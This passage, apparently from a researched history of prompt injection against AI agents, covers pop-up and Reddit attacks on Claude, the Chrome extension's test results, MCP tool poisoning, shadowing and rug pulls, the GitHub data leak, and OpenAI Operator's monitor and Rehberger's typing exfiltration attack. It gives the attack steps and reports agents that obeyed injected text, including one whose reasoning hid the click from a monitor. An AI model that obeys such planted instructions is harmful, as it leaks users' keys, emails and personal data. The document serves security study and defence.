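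The 86% comes from the main test, in which the pop-up echoed the user's actual request, something an advertiser or a hacked website would rarely have. When a model had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4-Turbo on desktop screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on the websites. When the pop-up's text was "click here", with no coordinates, GPT-4-Turbo clicked it in only 11.3% of steps. Zhang and colleagues regard the coordinates as relatively unimportant to the attack, which is true for the agents that received numbered labels for everything on the screen, but not for an agent working from the picture alone, as Claude does in computer use. However, Claude's training in counting pixels may have made it better than GPT-4-Turbo at finding the button without coordinates.

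An instruction to ignore pop-ups had no effect when it was placed in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Repeating a warning at every step worked much better, until the researchers removed the words "Please click" from the pop-up. The agent then clicked the pop-up in 10.4% of steps and, because a task has many steps, at least once in 44% of tasks. In at least one case, the agent's written reasoning was correct and didn't mention the pop-up, yet the agent clicked where the pop-up directed. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this.

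Zhang and colleagues ran Claude in the benchmarks' generic agent software, without Anthropic's computer-use tools, so their results are evidence about the model and only indirectly about the beta.

### Reddit posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues attacked Anthropic's agent itself on the live web in February 2025, and described the attacks in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025). They also attacked MultiOn, another commercial web agent, but its maker took it offline before they could measure success rates.

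In all of Li and colleagues' attacks, a user asks the agent to buy or install something, the agent searches the web and finds a Reddit post, and the post sends it to the attacker's website, which contains the harmful instructions. This keeps the instructions off Reddit, where moderators might notice them. To avoid catching real users, the researchers advertised a nonexistent refrigerator, a subject so obscure that a few posts were enough to appear in search results.

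They tried three goals:

- Claude was to type the user's credit card number and address into a form on the fake manufacturer's site.
- It was to download and run a program presented as a VPN client, from a site made to look suspicious.
- It was to write to the user's parents from the user's own Gmail account, asking for money or for card details.

Each attack worked in all 10 trials, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An attack with a 75% success rate would still work in all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The trials also began at the attacker's post. Li and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would come across such a post by itself, because that would have meant flooding popular forums with them.

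Some of the attacks also depended on the developer ignoring Anthropic's documentation, which advised against putting sensitive details in the system prompt. The researchers had put the card number and Gmail login there, so Claude could give away the number and log in to the account. The download attack needed no secrets.

For comparison, Li and colleagues gave Claude the fake shop's address directly, without the Reddit post, and the theft of the card details failed in all 10 trials. They conclude that the attack works because the agent trusts a well-known platform. They also found that the plainest posts, with no pictures and hardly any justification, worked best. Not every attack depends on that trust, since Rehberger's worked without a Reddit post, although he was asking Claude to run a program rather than fill in a payment form.

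### A closed copy of the web

Attacks on the live web are hard to repeat and can hurt bystanders. Three months later, *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connected a virtual Linux desktop to private copies of a web forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. An attack could therefore start in a forum comment and delete files on the desktop without touching the live web.

The attacker in this test can write only where ordinary users can, in a comment, a chat message or a shared file. Zeyi Liao also led the 2024 study *EIA*, which assumed the attacker could alter a page's code. Liao and colleagues now consider that one of the less realistic assumptions.

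In the user's tasks, the agent looks up how to install a program, configure the system or set up a project, and then does it. The attacker's goals are to steal files, to delete or corrupt them, or to disable part of the system. Combining these gives

9 user tasks × 24 attacker goals × 4 versions = 864 test cases

where the four versions come from vague or detailed user requests and from attacks in plain language or in code. In the main test, the agent starts with the attacker's text already in front of it. It gets three runs at each case, and one success counts as a success for the attacker.

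Special training for computer use gave no consistent protection against attacks. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 42.9%, slightly worse than the 39.3% for the ordinary version with generic software for controlling the computer. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the computer-use version did better, at 31.2% against 41.4%. OpenAI's agent Operator had the lowest rate, 7.6%, largely because it stopped to ask a person whether to continue. When the researchers let it continue every time, the rate rose to 30.9%.

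Claude sometimes tried to do what an attacker wanted but lacked the skill to finish, so its success rate understated the problem. Liao and colleagues used another model to check the records of each run for such attempts, and found them in 64.4% of cases for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent tried to steal files in at least half of the cases on each of the three sites. It succeeded in 26.7% of cases through the chat service, where sending a file is easier, but never through the forum or the file-sharing site, where it had to post or upload the stolen file.

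A more capable agent should then be easier to exploit unless its resistance improves at the same pace. Liao and colleagues tested this in a later version of the paper. They took 50 of the most successful attacks and made each agent find its own way from the start of the task:

| Claude model, computer-use version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 |
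| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reach the attacker's text in 15 cases, and in 7 others it tried to carry out the attack and failed. Opus 4.5 did not reach the text in 2 cases and failed in 1, so its attack success rate was 83%. Opus 4.6 spotted the attack in 25 cases and carried it out in the other 25, so lack of skill no longer protected the user.

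These percentages describe hard cases, since the researchers chose the 50 attacks because they had worked on earlier agents. The tasks are also hard because a user who asks an agent to install a program according to a forum post wants it to follow a stranger's instructions, as the user did with HiddenLayer's PDF. The injected text presents the harmful step as necessary for the installation. The best variant of two existing injection detectors caught only 30% of the attacks.

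Liao and colleagues tested Claude with Anthropic's computer-use tools, but used GPT-4o to translate Claude's actions into commands for their desktop. Their setup was therefore closer to the real product than the pop-up study's, but not as close as the one used in the Reddit attacks.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic released its 2024 computer-use beta with warnings but no attack success rates. In August 2025, it began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), published the same day, reported attack success rates and cited them as a reason to limit the pilot to 1,000 subscribers. The company later renamed the product Claude in Chrome.

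The risk was greater than in the beta because people's browsers are usually logged in to many accounts. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking, but with the new safeguards it identified the message as phishing.

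The full test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards included better standing instructions about sensitive data, a ban on some kinds of sites, such as financial services, and classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions. Anthropic had run the same kind of test on its older computer-use tools, where attacks succeeded more than 11.2% of the time.

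Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions placed in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Liao's *EIA*, published 11 months earlier, had already used hidden form fields against a research agent.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without complete protection. But the figures are for an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. By default, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as buying or publishing something. Users who read these requests carefully could have stopped many of the attacks, though it is unclear how many would.

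### Harder tests

Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans that December. By then the company had replaced its fixed list of test cases with a program that combines known attack techniques and is allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. Because the test changed, the 11.2% attack success rate from August can't be compared directly with the 1.4% that Anthropic published in November for Claude Opus 4.5.

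The November results allow a better comparison because Anthropic also tested the original pilot's safeguards against the new attacker. Those safeguards had cut the attack success rate by about half in August, but against the new attacker they reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. They had worked mainly on the attacks Anthropic knew about when it built them. The improved safeguards reduced the rates to 2.0% and 1.4%.

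In August 2026, Anthropic released its Chrome extension in full on every paid plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that none of the attacks in the older evaluation still worked against Anthropic's newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company had retired that evaluation. The new evaluation uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into systems to test them.

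| Published | Attacks | Version of Claude | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 fixed cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | From professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5, with safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | From professional red-teamers | Opus 5, with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

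With the strongest safeguards of November 2025, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when the attacks improved. Some of the increase may come from other changes, since in the newer test Anthropic let the model reason at length before acting and used a different grader. But the safeguards had again lost most of their effect, reducing the rate by less than one percentage point.

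This is a reason for caution about the zeros at the bottom of the table, which also come from attacks that Anthropic had when it built the defence. The models did improve in the same test, however, with the success rate of attacks before any safeguards falling from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The rate also fell in an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Both models did better in Anthropic's own browser tests. Anthropic gives a rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against known attack techniques, and the system card for Opus 5 reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

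Progress in the browser doesn't automatically carry over to the desktop. In February 2026, three months after the 1.4% result, Anthropic reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, as VentureBeat noted. Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's safety tests, have continued to cover the subject. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

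The August 2026 release also lets Claude take actions it considers safe without the user's approval, unless the user turns this off. A classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. This is close to the mode Anthropic advised against a year earlier. Anthropic's main evidence that the change is safe is the red-teamers' test, in which 0.3% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity, and none succeeded against the other newest models.

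## The Model Context Protocol

In November 2024, a month after its computer-use beta, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Attacks on computer use had appeared within three days of the beta. The first widely noted attack on MCP came about four months after the protocol's release, although researchers had described the underlying weakness in ChatGPT's plugins in 2023.

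### How a model learns about its tools

With MCP, a developer can write one connector for a service, such as GitHub or WhatsApp, and use it with any AI application that follows the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) calls the connector a server and the application a host, and uses "client" only for the part of the host that connects to a server. Most people use "client" for the whole application, such as Claude Desktop or the programming tool Cursor. Willison's *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) also uses "client" this way, and adds that a server is usually a program the user installs on their own computer.

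When a client connects, it asks the server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. One example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is get_weather, with the description "Get current weather information for a location". The client passes these details to the model. If the user then asks whether it is raining in New York, the model can request get_weather with "New York" as the input. The client sends this request, known as a tool call, to the server and gives the result to the model.

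The model needs each tool's description to choose the right tool, but the server's author writes these descriptions. The author can therefore put instructions into the same stream of text as the user's request. The application's developer may never have seen those instructions, because an MCP client discovers a server's tools at runtime, as Embrace The Red's *MCP* points out.

The original specification treated tools as arbitrary code and relied on user consent, saying that applications must get the user's explicit agreement before calling a tool. But only requirements written in capitals were binding, and the "must" in the consent rules was in lower case. The specification also said that MCP itself could not enforce these rules. It did not warn that a tool's description might be hostile.

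### Tool poisoning

On 1 April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published an attack in which the server is malicious. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name tool poisoning and demonstrated the attack on Cursor:

1. The user installs a server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also accepts a third input, called "sidenote".
2. The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read two files and copy them into the sidenote, "otherwise the tool will not work". One file typically holds the credentials for the user's other MCP servers. The other is the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers.
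3. Further instructions ask the model to explain the mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files.
4. The user asks for a sum. The model reads the files, and Cursor asks the user to approve the tool call.
5. The approval window does not show the key. The user agrees, and the server receives the files along with the two numbers.

In a second experiment, the attack worked without the user using the malicious tool. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address to prevent "proxying issues". Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing, because one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool.

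Reading the descriptions before installing a server would not always help, because the server can replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved it. Invariant calls this a rug pull.

Invariant soon combined these methods in an attack on a WhatsApp server, which Willison described on 9 April. A malicious server first offered a tool for getting a fact of the day. It later replaced the tool's description with one that made the model redirect the user's next WhatsApp message to the attacker and attach the message history. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen text off the edge of Cursor's approval window, which hid its horizontal scrollbar by default.

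Invariant gave no success rates, and its advice included using its own security tools. Some of its other recommendations take little work, such as showing users the full descriptions and storing a checksum (a short code computed from the text) to detect changes.

Iqbal and colleagues had anticipated the mechanism in their 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins. Invariant demonstrated it in Cursor, which could read files on the user's computer, so a tool description could now lead to the theft of a private key. Malicious add-on skills for personal agents exploited the same trust in 2026.

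### An attack before the first tool call

The security company Trail of Bits calls the same weakness "line jumping". Its *Jumping the line* explains why asking for consent before each tool call does not prevent it. The client fetches the tool descriptions as soon as it connects and adds them to the model's context, so the model has already read the attacker's text by the time the user is asked to approve a call.

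In Trail of Bits' example, a tool description claims that the user has an unusual operating system, almost identical to Linux, on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is a real command that lets every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. Claude Desktop and the other clients that Trail of Bits tested followed the instruction when they used other tools. The model carried the instruction between servers that had no connection to one another.

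A client that asks for approval would still show the user the altered command, and a user who knows what the prefix does can stop the attack. Trail of Bits argues that this is weak protection because people tend to ask an assistant for help with subjects they don't know well and are unlikely to notice the extra code. Some programming tools also let users turn off approval for commands.

### A private salary in a public repository

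Attacks can also arrive through trusted servers, so removing malicious ones would not solve the problem. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server.

The user in the demonstration had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (normally a bug report or a request) in a public repository, and the attacker opened one asking for information about the game's author. The user then asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to review the open issues. Claude read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary.

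By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. Invariant's attack depends on the user having chosen "Always Allow", which Invariant says many users do.

Invariant does not consider this a flaw in GitHub's code and argues that GitHub could not fix it alone. Invariant suggests restricting an agent to one repository per session. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) puts more weight on permissions, attributing the leak to users who gave the server blanket access to both public and private repositories. The two explanations are compatible, since narrower access would have kept the salary private but would not have made Claude less likely to follow the instructions in the issue.

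Almost every part of this attack was about two years old, as Rehberger's work on the Chat with Code plugin shows. MCP made such combinations much easier to set up, because a user could now connect several services to one model without waiting for a product that combined them.

### Two rules for combining tools

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a way to recognise dangerous combinations. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

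- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The GitHub agent had access to the private repositories, had read the attacker's issue and could open a public pull request. If any one of these had been missing, Claude might still have obeyed the attacker, but the attacker would not have received the data. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the model resisting injection. It also shows why checking servers one at a time isn't enough, since one server may supply the private data and another the means of sending it out.

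Meta published a broader version on 31 October 2025. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises it, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change something or communicate externally. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes this as a generalisation of the trifecta. The main addition is "change something", which matters because an agent that deletes a company's files does serious damage even if it sends nothing to the attacker.

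Both rules have gaps. Meta's diagram labels any two of its properties "Safe", but an agent with only two can still do harm. When Claude wiped a container's files following instructions in HiddenLayer's PDF, it was processing untrusted input and changing the system, but it had no private data. If any machine worth protecting counts as a sensitive system, Meta's rule would cover this case, but it would also stop most agents that run commands from reading anything written by a stranger.

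It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. A user who trusts a poisoned server won't count its descriptions as untrusted content. External communication can be just as hard to spot. A tool that only fetches web pages can leak data through the addresses it requests, as Rehberger showed when he stole an email through ChatGPT plugins.

Following the rules also has drawbacks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It needs all three properties to do its job. Its developer can remove one, which makes the assistant less useful, or have a person approve the risky steps, which brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

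### Flaws that a patch can fix

Some weaknesses in MCP software have nothing to do with language models. Willison gives the example of a server that displays notifications by adding the text of a message to a system command. If the message contains a command of its own, the computer may run that too. Programmers have long known how to prevent this, and correcting the code stops the attack.

CVE-2025-49596, listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is a flaw of this ordinary kind. According to the NSA, MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted input without verifying it, which let attackers run their own code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

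The NSA lists this flaw, along with Invariant's GitHub and WhatsApp attacks, among its examples of real-world MCP security issues. Developers could protect themselves from CVE-2025-49596 by updating MCP Inspector, but no update to the WhatsApp server would have stopped the model from reading the malicious server's description. An injection can also exploit an ordinary software bug by making the model send a server the text that triggers it.

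### Studies of servers and clients

In June 2025, Hasan and colleagues published one of the first large studies, which examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%, or roughly 137 and 104 servers. The developers of the servers with tool poisoning were not necessarily attackers. Instructions in a tool's description can also serve commercial purposes, as Expedia's probably did in its ChatGPT plugin.

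Another study, MCPTox, measured how models respond to poisoned descriptions. According to a summary by Huang and colleagues, it used 353 real tools from 45 live servers and tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for an agent using OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks can also fail without a refusal, when a model ignores the instruction or fails to carry it out.

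In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on seven clients to find out how much protection the client provides. The first was Invariant's adding tool, with one of the two files changed. The others tried to log everything the user did with other tools, create a disguised link to a phishing site, and download and run a script from the internet. They counted an attack as partly successful if it ran with warnings or limits.

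| Client | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues report attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Four other clients also had no fully successful attack. These rates are very rough because the study tested only four attacks per client. Some results are weak evidence of a client's defences. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the phishing test because they run in a text terminal, which cannot display a disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script only when explicitly instructed to, and refused if the address looked suspicious.

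Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't establish this because the clients did not all use the same model. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used several models under its default settings. Much of the protection also came from the model. The researchers attribute the failure of the file theft in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by the model. The better evidence for their conclusion is that the same attack partly worked in Claude Code, which ran the same model as Claude Desktop.

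The test gives firmer evidence about which safeguards the clients lacked. Five of the seven accepted tool descriptions without any automatic check, and the other two checked them only partially. Claude Desktop and Cline included all of a tool's inputs in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones. Invariant had exploited the same weakness in Cursor seven months earlier.

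*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in the defences that companies and academics have proposed. It sorted attacks on MCP by who can best stop them, from the model's maker to the registries that distribute servers. Most defences concentrate on the tools. Fewer protect the application that coordinates the tools, the network connection or the supply of servers, although a rug pull, for example, depends on how servers distribute changes.

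### Four months without a widely noted attack

The weakness was easy to exploit, since the attack on Cursor took a few sentences in a tool description, and there were enough people able to find it. Jason Martin had published HiddenLayer's attack on computer use two days after the beta came out. But HiddenLayer's post *MCP* (Schulz, Martin and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 10 April 2025, more than four months after the protocol's release.

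More likely, there was little to attack at first. Computer use was a working agent at launch, but a new standard becomes a target only after people have installed servers and connected their accounts. The early posts support this. Invariant Labs introduced its attack by describing MCP's rapid spread, and mentioned that the automation company Zapier was handling millions of requests. A week later, Willison wrote that the security problems were becoming clearer as more people experimented with the protocol.

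Adoption by other companies clearly shaped the research. Invariant ran its first experiments on Cursor, which Anthropic does not make, and named OpenAI and Zapier among the companies affected. It is harder to show that any one company's decision, including OpenAI's, drew researchers in, because support from large vendors and the numbers of servers and users were all growing in the same weeks. Researchers were also reading one another's work. Willison's post discussed Invariant's attacks and an earlier article by Elena Cross, all published within about ten days. The evidence favours growing use over the protocol's release as the trigger for the research.

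Academic papers followed the same timing. Huang and colleagues cite 24 preprints on MCP that can be dated to a month. Four appeared between March and May 2025, and the other 20 between June 2025 and January 2026.

Peer-reviewed papers took longer to appear. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026. Chu counted seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security, though the passage cites only six. Security companies published the early attacks on their blogs, and the survey's search method leaves out most company advisories and conference talks, so the survey is a poor guide to when the research began.

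Huang and colleagues cite a directory that listed more than 18,000 MCP servers about a year after the protocol's release. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits at over 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. The NSA concluded that the protocol's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model".

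### Changes to the specification

The protocol's maintainers added a warning about tool descriptions six days before Invariant published its attack. The revision of 26 March 2025, available in a copy on the MCP server directory Glama (2025), advises treating "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The warning left a practical problem unsolved, because even if a client distrusts a description, the model still has to read it to use the tool.

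The same revision introduced the annotations that the warning mentions. Servers can use these labels to mark a tool as, for example, read-only, destructive or in contact with the outside world. If a tool has no labels, the client should assume the worst. The labels can help a client decide when to ask for approval, but as the Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in March 2026, a malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Annotations also do not help a model resist injection.

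Later revisions mostly dealt with logins and permissions. In June 2025 the specification began requiring clients to take a step that prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, which give access to a user's accounts. It also gained a page of security advice, which the maintainers updated that November. A separate proposal set security requirements for clients that install local servers with one click, because attackers could hide harmful commands in a server's configuration. The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened authorisation again, according to the protocol's list of changes. None of these changes stops a model from following malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

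Some people working on MCP have proposed labels that would address the lethal trifecta more directly. GitHub and OpenAI staff drafted one set after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. With such labels, a client could detect that a session had taken in untrusted content and then require approval for anything that might send data out. The MCP maintainers listed five such proposals in March 2026. An updated post by Nuri (2025) noted that the specification still had only the original five annotations in October. But most of the clients Nuri checked now acted on these annotations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI required them for the connectors and plugins they reviewed.

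The Model Context Protocol roadmap published after the July revision prioritises authorisation and verifying agents' identity, but doesn't mention poisoned descriptions. Rug pulls also remain possible, because a server may still change its tools. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients did not ask for approval again when a description changed. The current specification recommends, but still does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

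## OpenAI's Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, ChatGPT agent in July and the Atlas browser in October. Each could access more of a user's data than the last. Anthropic had released its computer use feature three months before Operator. According to press reports, OpenAI was slower partly because it worried about prompt injection.

### The delay

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch Operator in January. On 7 January 2025, The Decoder updated *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) with a report from the technology news site The Information that concern about prompt injection had delayed the launch. In *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, Landymore recounts the report's example of an agent that goes shopping for a user and lands on a malicious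 site, where text instructs it to log in to the user's email and steal credit card details. An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent in control of a computer is exposed to more of these attacks and can do far more damage when one succeeds.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. Other OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and then mostly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

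Zaremba was talking about a competitor, and Anthropic had released a beta for developers, not consumers. But he was right that Anthropic left much of the protection to those developers.

The evidence for the delay is weaker because it comes from a single news report. Operator also came out in the month Bloomberg had named in November, so any delay was either short or mostly over by then. If that news report is right, though, the threat of injection affected when OpenAI released an agent as well as its warnings.

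### What OpenAI measured before launching Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Like Claude, its model looked at screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard, but OpenAI ran the browser on its own servers and users watched it through a website. Willison noted that the demonstration version often asked for confirmation. It also had a "take control" option, which OpenAI's team used to enter credit card details themselves.

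OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups risks by their source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that attacks the model. OpenAI's staff first attacked a version with no safeguards. The company then added safeguards and gave Operator to outside testers in 20 countries. The testers built mock websites and emails for some of their attacks to avoid hurting anyone, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world cases.

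OpenAI's main injection test used 31 scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% against the final model. Only the 23% matches a whole number of scenarios (7 of 31), so OpenAI presumably ran each scenario several times and averaged the results.

OpenAI chose test scenarios that had already fooled its models, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary injections. But it also knew these attacks while it was building the defences, which made the test easier. Staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

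In one of the successes in the card, a user asked Operator to check Gmail, and the inbox contained an injection about a survey. Operator told the user that there was an email "from you" with a survey "that you requested me to complete", and asked whether to go ahead. But it had mistaken the attacker's request for the user's, so the user was safe only if they noticed the error and said no.

OpenAI also added a monitoring model that checks the screen while Operator works and pauses Operator when it detects a likely injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from the red-teaming sessions (99% recall), missing only a borderline case that hadn't fooled Operator. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90%. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 screens from normal use, or about one in 300.

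The monitor's 90% precision would not hold on the real web, where injections are much rarer than in the test. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, a million screens would contain 100, and the monitor would catch 99 while raising about 3,400 false alarms. Fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct. Users who had dismissed dozens of false warnings might well dismiss a real one too.

The monitor's recall also depends on how familiar the attacks are. To show how quickly it could update the monitor, OpenAI reported that it had raised recall from 79% to 99% in one day after a red-teaming session found new attacks. The 79% figure may be a better estimate of recall on attacks that nobody has reported yet.

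### Confirmations and Watch Mode

Operator's other safeguards did not depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before finalising any action that affects the state of the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. It was also meant to refuse some high-risk tasks, including bank transactions, and did so 94% of the time.

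On sensitive websites such as email services, Watch Mode required the user to supervise Operator, pausing it whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly to catch the model's own mistakes. When it gave the model 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the model made 13 errors. Five of them were severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

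Operator's requests for approval also provided much of its protection against attackers, as Liao and colleagues found when they let it continue every time it stopped to ask. A user who approves every request would lose that protection.

In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers use the model in their own programs, including outside a browser. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, more than double the score of the first computer-use version of Claude. OpenAI warned that an injection could do more harm in this setting, because the model might be operating a developer's real machine. It provided a ready-made container and passed on the monitor's warnings, but left developers to decide how to respond.

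### The typing attack

Johann Rehberger paid for a month of Operator to test whether he could hijack it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, from February 2025, describes the safeguards he encountered. Operator prompted him to monitor its actions on GitHub and Outlook, and it sometimes requested confirmation in the chat for a particular action. A more intrusive warning could stop the whole session, typically when Operator moved from one website to another. It sometimes took 20 seconds or more to appear, and it usually warned only that a site might contain conflicting instructions, without identifying them.

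These safeguards stopped most of Rehberger's direct attacks. In one, he used a GitHub issue to instruct Operator to change the user's GitHub status. Operator opened the right page and typed the attacker's text, but it asked for confirmation before clicking the button to save it. The first time he tried this, Operator changed the status without asking, but he couldn't reproduce that result. His other attempts to make Operator click "Update" buttons generally failed.

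However, Rehberger noticed that Operator hardly ever asked for permission to type. He built a web page that sent text to his server as soon as anyone entered it, with no button to click. The full attack worked like this:

1. The user asks Operator to look at a GitHub issue, which contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The instructions send Operator to Rehberger's page, which they present as a useful tool.
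3. Operator opens the account settings of another website where the user is logged in, and copies the user's private details.
4. It returns to Rehberger's page and enters the details, and his server receives them immediately.

With this method, Rehberger obtained a user's private email address from the forum Hacker News and an address and phone number from Booking.com. He used only his own test or demonstration accounts, so he exposed no one else's data.

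The attack exploited OpenAI's definition of a risky action. Typing in a text box normally changes nothing until the user submits the form, so Operator did not ask for confirmation before typing, but on Rehberger's page typing alone was enough to disclose the data.

Rehberger gave no success rates, and the monitor caught some of his tests. When he tried again a few days later, it had not learned from them. He sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before publishing. They worked reliably for roughly two weeks and then stopped, but he couldn't tell what OpenAI had changed.

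Rehberger also observed that the safeguards usually intervened at the last moment, after Operator had carried out most of the attacker's instructions. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had no fix for prompt injection and was trying to catch the dangerous actions that resulted.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, to create ChatGPT agent. The company said people had been giving Operator many tasks better suited to deep research. ChatGPT agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running code, and access to connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI also planned to offer it to more people.

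An injection could now do more harm because the agent had more tools available at once, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged. The card compares the new agent with two versions of Operator, the original and a later one based on OpenAI's o3 model. It gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted, and subtracting these from 100% gives the attack success rates:

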